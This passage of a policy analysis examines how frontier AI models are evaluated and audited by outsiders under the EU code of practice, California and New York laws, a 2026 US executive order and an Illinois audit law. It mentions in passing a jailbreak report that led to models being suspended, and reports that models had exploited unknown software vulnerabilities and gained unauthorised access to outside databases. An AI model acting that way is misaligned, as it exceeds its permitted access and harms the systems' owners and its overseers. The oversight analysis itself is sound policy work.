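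Developers must provide all this access only "as appropriate", and they must consider the security risks of granting it. Under the third draft, developers were to grant the lowest level of access that would still allow rigorous testing, but the draft also mentioned full access to the model's weights where necessary. The final text contains neither statement. An evaluator who is refused more access therefore has little in the text to cite, but the AI Office can demand the weights under its own powers.

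Outside evaluators cannot stop a release. The developer must tell the AI Office why it chose them and whether and how their input influenced its decision, and must provide any reports they have made available. Evaluators control the publication of their findings, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. If the developer used no outside evaluators, it must explain which exemption applied.

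### Access after release

Some dangers emerge only after many people have had time to experiment with a model. Signatories must therefore give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access after release to look for problems the first tests missed. The access covers the most capable public version, its chains of thought where they exist, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must publish their criteria for selecting applicants, and can set stricter criteria for the less protected version. This duty also does not apply to a similarly safe model. The third draft had no such exception for testing after release.

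The code also protects these evaluators from retaliation. Testing a model's safeguards requires trying to bypass them, which can look just like misuse. Without protection, the company might close the tester's account or sue. Signatories promise to do neither in response to testing or publication, provided the evaluators follow the company's procedure for disclosing weaknesses and do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse users' private data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat.

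Under that procedure, the company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It may delay longer in exceptional cases, for example if publication would show attackers how to exploit an unfixed weakness. The second draft had suggested a notice period of 60 days, and the third a maximum of 30 calendar days.

The protection covers only a developer's own actions. An "adequate number" of evaluators could also mean two or two hundred, so a company that wanted little outside scrutiny could admit very few and still argue that it had kept its commitment.

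### Security reviews and compliance audits

Independent security reviewers check whether someone could steal the model, not how dangerous it is. The second draft called for "frequent security reviews by an accredited third party". Appendix 4.5 of the final text requires regular outside reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and only as appropriate to reduce systemic risks. A large company with an experienced security team may therefore need none. Developers must include any available report from an outside review in their own report to the AI Office. The code's security rules do not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

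The code also does not require an outside compliance audit like the one in Illinois. At least once a year, signatories must assess whether they have followed their safety framework and whether it is still good enough, but their own staff can do this. The experts' second draft listed a positive assessment by an external auditor as one possible sign of success. After developers complained of too much paperwork, the third draft dropped the separate check on whether they had followed their frameworks. The final text restored the check but did not require an outsider to carry it out.

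### What the public can learn about these evaluations

A signatory's report to the AI Office must describe the access and resources its outside evaluators had, or the signatory can arrange for the evaluators to send this information to the Office directly. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

The public is entitled only to a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. They need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model. CSET criticises these limits because they make it harder for outsiders to examine a company's safety practices.

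The code does not require a company to tell the public who tested a model, for how long or with what access. What the public learns about a model therefore depends on what developers and evaluators choose to release and on other laws, such as California's requirement that large developers disclose how far they involved third parties. Developers who publish more also face more criticism, so a detailed account of testing may reflect a company's openness as much as the quality of the tests.

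As a result, outsiders cannot easily tell how often signatories have relied on each exemption. In July 2026, a month before the Commission's first formal requests for information, signatories and the AI Office discussed how to carry out measures in the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

### Do the exemptions empty the rule?

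Critics of the exemptions can point out that developers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and have an incentive to say they do because an outside evaluation costs money, takes weeks and may produce embarrassing results. The light-weight benchmarks used to compare models can also miss the dangers that a longer evaluation is meant to find.

The exemptions can also build on each other. Suppose a company finds no evaluator for model A, assesses the model itself and releases it. Model A can then serve as the safe reference for model B, which needs no outside evaluation either, and B can in turn serve as the reference for C. The definition of a reference model does not require that an outsider has ever tested it. If each model is slightly more capable than the last, the small increases may add up to a large one, although the safety margin should make this harder.

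The main reply is that skilled evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on models with new risks. As a rough example, suppose ten developers each release four models a year, and each model needs 20 business days of outside testing for each of the four risks that the code always covers. This comes to 160 evaluations and 3,200 working days, enough to keep about 15 teams busy all year. If three of every four models are smaller or lightly updated versions of the fourth, and outsiders test only the fourth, four teams can do the work. Evaluators would learn little from repeating the same tests on a cheaper model that does worse at everything.

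This is a good defence of the exemption for similarly safe models, which a developer could hardly use for a major new model without stretching the text. It is a weaker defence of the exemption for cases where no evaluator is available, which applies however dangerous the model is. A company could release the most capable model in the world without outside testing if it searched for an evaluator and found none. The shortage of evaluators could also perpetuate itself. As interface argued, a firm requirement would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. If developers can easily go without outside evaluation, fewer people will invest in the staff and secure facilities it requires.

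The first draft would have directed outside evaluation to the most severe dangers, but the exemptions in the final text direct it mainly to new ones. If model A has already shown a worrying ability to help with cyberattacks, and its developer has judged the risk acceptable because of the model's safeguards, an equally capable model B with the same safeguards needs no new outside evaluation before release. A much weaker model that is still in the systemic-risk class might need outside evaluation for all four risks if its developer has no suitable reference model.

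The effect of the outside-evaluation default depends largely on whether the AI Office checks developers' reasons for using an exemption. It could ask for the benchmark scores behind a claim of similarity, or find out whether evaluators were available when a company said it could not hire any. These checks require skilled staff, and when the experts who led the drafting of the chapter presented the final text, they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit technical specialists faster and at higher pay.

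## California and New York, 2024 and 2025: audit duties proposed and removed

In 2024 and 2025, legislators in California and New York wrote three bills that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. California's governor vetoed the first bill, and legislators removed the audit requirement from the other two before passing them. Both states instead passed laws requiring large developers to disclose how much they use outside evaluators.

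### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California's SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It had no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trained such a model would have had the same duties as Google. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Wiener's next bill, summarises SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, including the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, they would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, and the bill prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk.

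The bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor each year to assess their compliance. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of the models covered. The public would have seen redacted records, and the attorney general could have demanded the full versions. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

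This compliance audit would have been demanding because the bill prohibited unreasonably risky releases. To check compliance with the whole bill, an auditor would have had to judge whether the developer had good reason to think its model was safe enough.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because he considered size a poor measure of risk. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model, such as whether it makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data, and he wanted regulation to rest on better evidence of where AI capabilities were heading. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act. The long passage of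 his message that the committee reprints contains no objection to outside audits.

Newsom was right that a compute threshold can miss dangerous models. A model trained only on biological data might use a small fraction of a general chatbot's training compute and still be more useful to someone designing a pathogen. This is a reason for the law to cover such models too, but it does little to justify leaving out the largest ones. His point about use applies better to harms such as unfair hiring decisions than to those SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot at home.

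### What the California report recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how the state should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. In June 2025 it published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify".

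The group considered transparency valuable but insufficient, because developers can disclose only what they know, and they do not fully understand the risks of such a new and complex technology. It therefore called outside risk assessment essential, in passages quoted at length in the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53. Thousands of people are willing to look for a model's dangers, far more than any company employs or hires. They also come from more places and professions than a developer's staff, so they notice different problems. Those without commercial ties to the developer have less reason to play down what they find.

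The group supported this with examples from other industries. Tobacco companies hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. Energy companies ran simulations that predicted serious harms, and the group believed that independent assessment could have given policymakers solid evidence in time to limit the damage. It also thought AI developers could benefit, because having outsiders verify a company's safety claims may reduce its legal liability, and companies might start to compete on safety. It suggested that states could draw on the expertise of federal AI institutions to run standardised evaluations.

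These arguments support independent evaluation by many people more than they support a compliance audit. An auditor can be independent, but a single firm cannot provide the number or variety of evaluators that the group had in mind. Others soon treated the two as the same. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), a newsletter on state legislation, reported that the group had recommended third-party audits, and the Assembly committee used the group's arguments to justify an audit.

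People who commented on a draft of the report in March 2025 pointed out practical obstacles. There were few established evaluators and no agreed evaluation standards, and evaluators had trouble getting access to models.

The group also advised on what should trigger a law's requirements. It thought training compute worked best as a first filter, an easy way to find developers who may need closer scrutiny. It cautioned against thresholds based on company size, since a small developer can build a powerful and risky model, while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

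### SB 53: an audit from 2030, then none

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relied on transparency and at first required no audit. In July 2025 he agreed to committee amendments that would have required every large developer to hire an independent auditor at least once a year from January 1, 2030. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety framework, and whether any part of the framework was too unclear to judge compliance. Reporting unclear parts would have discouraged companies from making promises too vague to check, such as "appropriate" testing.

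The developer would have had to give the auditor everything it produced under the law and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor would have needed at least one expert in corporate compliance and one in the technical safety of AI models. The safety expert could have been the kind of specialist that evaluators employ, but the bill did not require the auditor to test a model. The developer would have kept the full report. The attorney general would have received a high-level summary within 30 days, and the public would have seen only anonymised, combined information from these summaries.

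The Assembly committee compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam. It chose 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, and argued that governments should help create markets that serve the public when economic forces do not. It also mistakenly cited New York's legislature as having just passed a bill with an audit requirement, which legislators there had removed.

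On September 5, about seven weeks after the committee's hearing, amendments removed California's audit requirement too. According to the committee's September analysis, this and other changes were meant to address "opposition concerns". The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress were among those who opposed the bill or demanded changes, but the analysis does not identify who objected to the audit or why. A shortage of auditors would have been a weak reason, since the requirement would not have taken effect for more than four years.

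The same round of amendments weakened several other provisions that affected outside evaluators.

| | Draft of July 2025 | Final bill, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Safety framework | How far and in what way the developer will use third parties, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments | The developer's approach to using third parties |
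| Report on a new model | Evaluators' results, independence, time and access, and any limits the developer placed on them | How far third-party evaluators were involved |
| Protection for outside evaluators who report dangers to the state | Yes | No, only for certain employees |
| Revenue above which a developer is "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |

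Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### What a developer must still disclose in California

A large frontier developer must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It must also explain in its safety framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards.

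A developer can answer "not at all" to both. The Assembly committee describes the rule on frameworks as a duty to disclose "whether third parties are involved", though one could also read it as assuming that every developer uses them. Developers that do use third parties have no minimum to meet, so an expert who spends an afternoon with the public chatbot counts as an evaluator, as does a team that spends two months with a version without safeguards. The July draft would have shown the difference by requiring developers to disclose the evaluators' time and access.

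The law does make a developer's own promises partly enforceable. A large developer must follow its framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A company whose framework promises outside tests for every new model must arrange them or change the framework, and it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This makes promises more credible, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

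The revenue threshold leaves another gap. A company that earns $600 million a year and trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have to report on catastrophic risks and outside evaluators. A start-up that earns $400 million and trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, more than four times as much compute, could limit its report to basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Under SB 1047, each company would have needed a yearly audit if its model cost more than $100 million.

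Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it equated size with danger, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the same compute threshold and adds company size as a criterion. While SB 53 was before the legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association raised the same objection. They quoted the expert group's warning about company-based thresholds and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

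Legislators left developers largely responsible for matching their precautions to the danger. They wrote in the findings of the July draft that safety will depend partly on large developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". A developer may set several capability thresholds in its framework and promise more outside testing at each one, but the law does not require it to.

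### New York's RAISE Act

State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores proposed stricter audits in New York that would start earlier. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, would have required yearly audits as soon as it took effect, or 90 days after a company first qualified as a large developer. At that stage, the bill defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

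The auditor would have checked compliance with all of the bill's main safety duties. These included putting appropriate safeguards in place and not deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. As with SB 1047, the auditor could hardly have avoided judging whether a model was safe enough. The auditor's report would have covered any violations, suggested improvements, and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. The company would have had to publish the report with redactions and show the attorney general the full text on request.

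Legislators dropped the audit requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. MultiState attributes the change to concerns about the audit's cost and effectiveness. The version that passed still banned unreasonably risky deployments. It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, but it did not give any third party a right to access the model or the records.

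New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes and sign it on the understanding that the legislature will amend it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with that of SB 53. She signed the act on December 19, 2025, and the agreed amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

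*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the final law requires the same safety frameworks as California's and much the same reports on new models, including the statement on outside evaluators. The law also uses California's thresholds for compute and revenue. Repeat violations carry higher fines, of up to $3 million, and developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

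New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. The office can add reporting and publication requirements to improve safety and transparency. It could perhaps use this power to make developers disclose how much time and access their evaluators had.

### The New York bill of May 2026

Gounardes proposed an audit again in the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which he introduced on May 15, 2026. It would add yearly "third party verification" to the RAISE Act for every large frontier developer. The verifier would check four matters:

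- whether the developer has followed its safety framework;
- whether parts of the framework need more clarity or detail;
- whether the developer's redactions of published documents are lawful;
- whether its statements to the public or the government about catastrophic risk contradict the verifier's findings.

This is a compliance audit, narrower than the one Gounardes proposed in 2025 because the final RAISE Act contains fewer duties to check. But the last two items would help readers of published safety reports. Only the developer now knows whether it removed a paragraph to protect a trade secret or to hide an embarrassing result. The verifier would see the full documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the assessment.

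Until the end of 2028, developers could choose any verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. They could not make payment depend on the result. The state office would have to write rules by July 2028 on accrediting verifiers and on how much access they need. From January 1, 2029, developers could use only accredited verifiers. The office could temporarily bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs at AI developers. It would review the rules each year, considering new scientific knowledge about catastrophic risk and gaps in the verification so far.

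The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing, but the full report would be exempt from public records requests. A developer that broke these rules could be fined as much as for other violations of the RAISE Act. The bill does not require more frequent or deeper verification of more dangerous models, although the office could take danger into account when it sets the rules on access.

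### Is disclosure enough?

Anthropic supported SB 53 and argued in a letter to the Assembly committee that disclosure was a better way to apply "trust but verify" than the technical mandates of SB 1047. Several leading developers already published safety frameworks and test results. Anthropic feared that competition would tempt them to cut back, which a legal duty would prevent. Disclosure is also inexpensive and can start at once, even where there are few qualified auditors. Audits introduced too early could do harm, because without agreed standards auditors might approve the paperwork and reassure the public more than the evidence warrants.

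*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds a political argument for the same conclusion. It observes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resemble industry practice became law. This may explain why Wiener and Gounardes dropped their audit requirements in 2025, but it is little evidence of whether disclosure works, and the Illinois audit law of 2026 shows that legislators can sometimes go further. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, also favours a narrow law, but cautions that the California law's value depends on how well the state carries it out and whether it keeps the definition of a frontier model up to date.

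The main argument against relying on disclosure is that nobody outside the company can tell whether the disclosures are true. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that without outside verification the state may enforce the law only in "fairly egregious" cases. If a company promised to test a version of each model without safeguards but tested only the public version, the attorney general would probably find out only if an employee came forward.

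*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more thorough audit. Outsiders would verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against standards, with deep, secure access to non-public information. The paper also proposes "AI Assurance Levels", which would show readers what they must assume to trust an audit's conclusions. A reader might have to assume, for instance, that the company gave the auditor complete records. These labels would reduce the danger of false reassurance by making it harder to mistake a superficial audit for a deep one.

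The shortage of auditors was a good reason to begin with disclosure in 2025, but a poor reason to cancel an audit planned for 2030. It also does not explain why legislators cut the details that make disclosure useful. A developer already knows how long its evaluators worked, what they could see and what it forbade them to publish, so it could report this at almost no cost without hiring an auditor.

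### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but its influence on outside evaluation is hard to measure. The yearly state reports it requires from 2027 cover safety incidents and whistleblower complaints but need not include the number of developers that used outside evaluators. Anyone who wants that number must compile it from the companies' own reports, which are hard to compare because the law does not define the "extent" of an evaluator's involvement. Even a high number would not prove that the law had worked, since some developers used outside evaluators before it existed.

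In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) review how California should carry out the law. They call the law a critical first step but conclude that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They also note that some risks had become real in the year since the law passed, as models had exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

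In their account, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. But California's authorities have limited ways to verify them. They receive incident reports, employee complaints, and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. SB 53 does not let them demand access to a model and test it, as the EU's AI Office can.

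## The US government as evaluator before release, from June 2026

Since 2024, a federal agency has tested some models before release, with their developers' consent. President Donald Trump planned a larger scheme, described as voluntary, in an executive order of June 2, 2026. But within four weeks, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of its next one.

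### CAISI's earlier tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, is a testing body within the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it models to test before release since 2024, and many other leading developers later agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The James Madison Institute also describes a proposal by the policy analysts Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier to build on these tests without a new law. Developers would agree to share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, so that the government could identify threats and coordinate a response.

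The Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). This may have made CAISI's findings harder for the public to see.

### What the order provides

The order appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had 60 days to set up the scheme. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, while CISA helps defend civilian ones. The order does not mention CAISI, but the agencies must consult its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

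The agencies' first task was to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* gives the example of finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The California and Illinois laws instead define frontier models by training compute. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model performed.

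Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of this assessment. In practice, the NSA can test a public model as any customer could, but it needs the developer's help to test one before release.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers can:

- ask whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
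- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, according to TechTarget. The 30 days in the final version come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company gave the government a model on August 2, its partners on September 1 and the public on September 22, the public would get it 51 days after the government.

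The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute to support it, and the order cites none. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House also denied that it was overseeing AI models, saying that oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

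The order requires protection for developers' secrets. It does not specify whether the testers get a version of the model without safeguards, or what happens if they find a model too dangerous to release.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. By June, it offered a later version, Claude Mythos 5, and a public version of that model, Claude Fable 5.

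On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive under export-control law. The directive led to a worldwide suspension of both models, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group that is suing for records of the government's scheme. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, says the directive banned foreigners from using Fable 5. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company with millions of users could hardly have checked all their nationalities in 90 minutes.

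According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials issued the directive in response to a report, apparently from Amazon, of a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards). They acted outside the new scheme, whose benchmark was not due until August, and had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for what was too dangerous. Transformer calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system".

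The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that a model's future outputs do not exist yet, and that the bureau itself does not consider potential access to them a "release" of technology. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the bureau had rescinded the Biden-era rule that created the category that would have covered model weights.

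The government first let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

An urgent order may have been justified. If a jailbreak gives anyone with an account expert-level help with hacking, waiting for a month of tests would be reckless. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a highly critical analysis from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But the government has disclosed almost nothing about how it made the decision, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the danger was or whether Anthropic had fixed it when the controls ended 18 days later.

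### OpenAI's limited launch

On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, quotes the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

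OpenAI had no legal duty to wait these 12 days, as far as anyone has disclosed. But it had just seen the government shut off a competitor's best models, which the Center for American Progress argues was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached a similar conclusion in a post on the day of the launch. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

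This is a fair description of what happened in June, though two cases are too few to show how the government treats every new model. Under a licensing law, companies would also know what they had to prove and how to appeal, whereas OpenAI's launch depended on talks for which the public has seen no rules.

### A framework that the government will not publish

The agencies finished the framework around August 1. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House decided to give the details only to participating companies. Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from Axios, which cited several sources briefed on White House meetings. Protect Democracy summarises Axios' reports in its court filing. By these accounts, the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have advanced capabilities that could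 threaten national security. It does not clearly define these terms. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and officials from several parts of the administration examine it.

The developer's employees reportedly have restricted access during this time. This would make theft harder, but strict limits could interrupt the developer's own safety tests in the last weeks before release.

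Protect Democracy asked for the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's list of them:

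- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31;
- a draft of the executive order from May, which the government cites as its record on the scheme's legal authority;
- 28 messages to AI developers, dated June 25 to September 17, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists. The first argument relies on an exemption for classified information. In August, however, an unnamed White House official had suggested to Axios that the framework was unclassified, but said the government still did not have to share it with everyone. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

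Officials were approving partners by June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the date on the framework, and they were still doing so in mid-September. The government therefore began choosing who could use the strongest models before it had finished the selection rules. The list does not include which models the government tested or what it found.

The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If it were public, developers could train their models to pass it, and attackers could learn which techniques worry the NSA most. These risks do not explain why the public cannot know which kinds of model are covered, who decides, or how a company can challenge the result. The European Commission has published its rules on these matters without publishing its tests.

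Conner (2026) also asks, in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could face conflicting demands from the White House and the EU's AI Office, which can legally require access to a model.

### How far scrutiny follows danger

The order uses a better trigger than the state laws because it depends on a model's hacking ability. A start-up with a small, cheap model that hacks expertly would fall below the California and Illinois thresholds, but the NSA could designate its model. An enormous chatbot with poor hacking skills would not qualify for designation. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes a government benchmark that can detect a dangerous threshold as the foundation that a workable mandatory system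 would need.

The order measures only one of the four dangers that the EU code always covers. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might score low on the NSA's benchmark and escape review. The framework's reported reference to national security may be broader, but nobody outside the process can check. The order also has a single threshold, so the same 30-day limit applies to a model that barely qualifies and to one that far exceeds every earlier model, although officials may test the second more thoroughly.

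The reported exclusion of open models is harder to defend. Before release, the developer of an open model still has the only copies and could give the government access, just as any other company could. After release, an export directive would be as futile as an EU recall. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities.

### Government or private testers

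Government testers have some advantages that a private firm cannot easily match. NSA staff with security clearances know foreign hackers' methods, including classified ones, and can better judge whether a model would give those hackers anything new. The developer neither chooses nor pays the testers. If a model discovers a flaw in software that runs power stations, the government can also help the operators fix it before the model becomes public. In July 2026 the administration launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for such work that the order had also required.

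The same agencies have interests of their own. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. The NSA's testers may be independent of the developer, but they work for an agency that might use the capability they are testing.

Most critics worry more about political independence. The Defense Department has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, and the administration has tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer found it hard to tell whether the June directive came from concern about safety or from dislike of the company. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

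The Center for American Progress warns that a president could use secret rules to give one party's national committee, but not the other's, a new model before an election, delay a competitor of a company in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. It offers no evidence that any of this has happened. The James Madison Institute makes the same point without referring to a particular president, warning that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whoever inherits it.

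Private evaluators have the opposite weakness, since those whom developers pay may be reluctant to offend them. But a biased private evaluator can do less harm than a biased government. Both can wrongly approve a dangerous model, but only the government can also keep a safe one off the market. RANE also says the government's restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

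A bill in Congress would instead license private auditors. The Center for American Progress would keep a role for the government but have Congress define it. Congress might give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The June order offers developers no comparable protection and expressly creates no rights they could enforce against the government. If a company gave officials its model for 30 days and they then asked it to wait longer, it could refuse. But if the government responded with another export directive, the company could not rely on the order in court.

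## Illinois, July 2026: the first US state law to require outside audits

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Most of the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the California and New York laws on safety frameworks, reports on new models and incident reports. The audit requirement, which legislators in those two states had dropped, starts a year later. The act requires auditors to check whether a developer keeps its promises, but does not require anyone to assess whether they are strict enough.

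### The audit, step by step

Every large frontier developer must have an audit. Whether a developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify on January 1, 2029, and would need an auditor from April 1.

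The Illinois law requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A company that hires an auditor late in 2028 might not have a report until 2029.

It is less clear who is responsible when one company trains a model and another modifies it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on the day of the Senate vote, deleted a rule that the original company would not count as the developer of a version modified by an unrelated company.

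The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. The act does not expressly require such an expert to work on each audit, though a firm might struggle to show competence without one. The auditor does not need a state licence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

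The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published with redactions. The developer may impose security limits, such as letting the auditor read documents only on the developer's premises. The act does not mention access to the model itself.

The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
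- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible;
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest, and how the firm manages such conflicts;
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

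The act does not define "internal controls" (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Latham & Watkins expects auditors to ask whether the people in charge of safety have enough authority and resources. The firm suggests that a developer could appoint a chief AI safety officer, have its board oversee catastrophic risk, and write down how staff should report incidents to senior managers.

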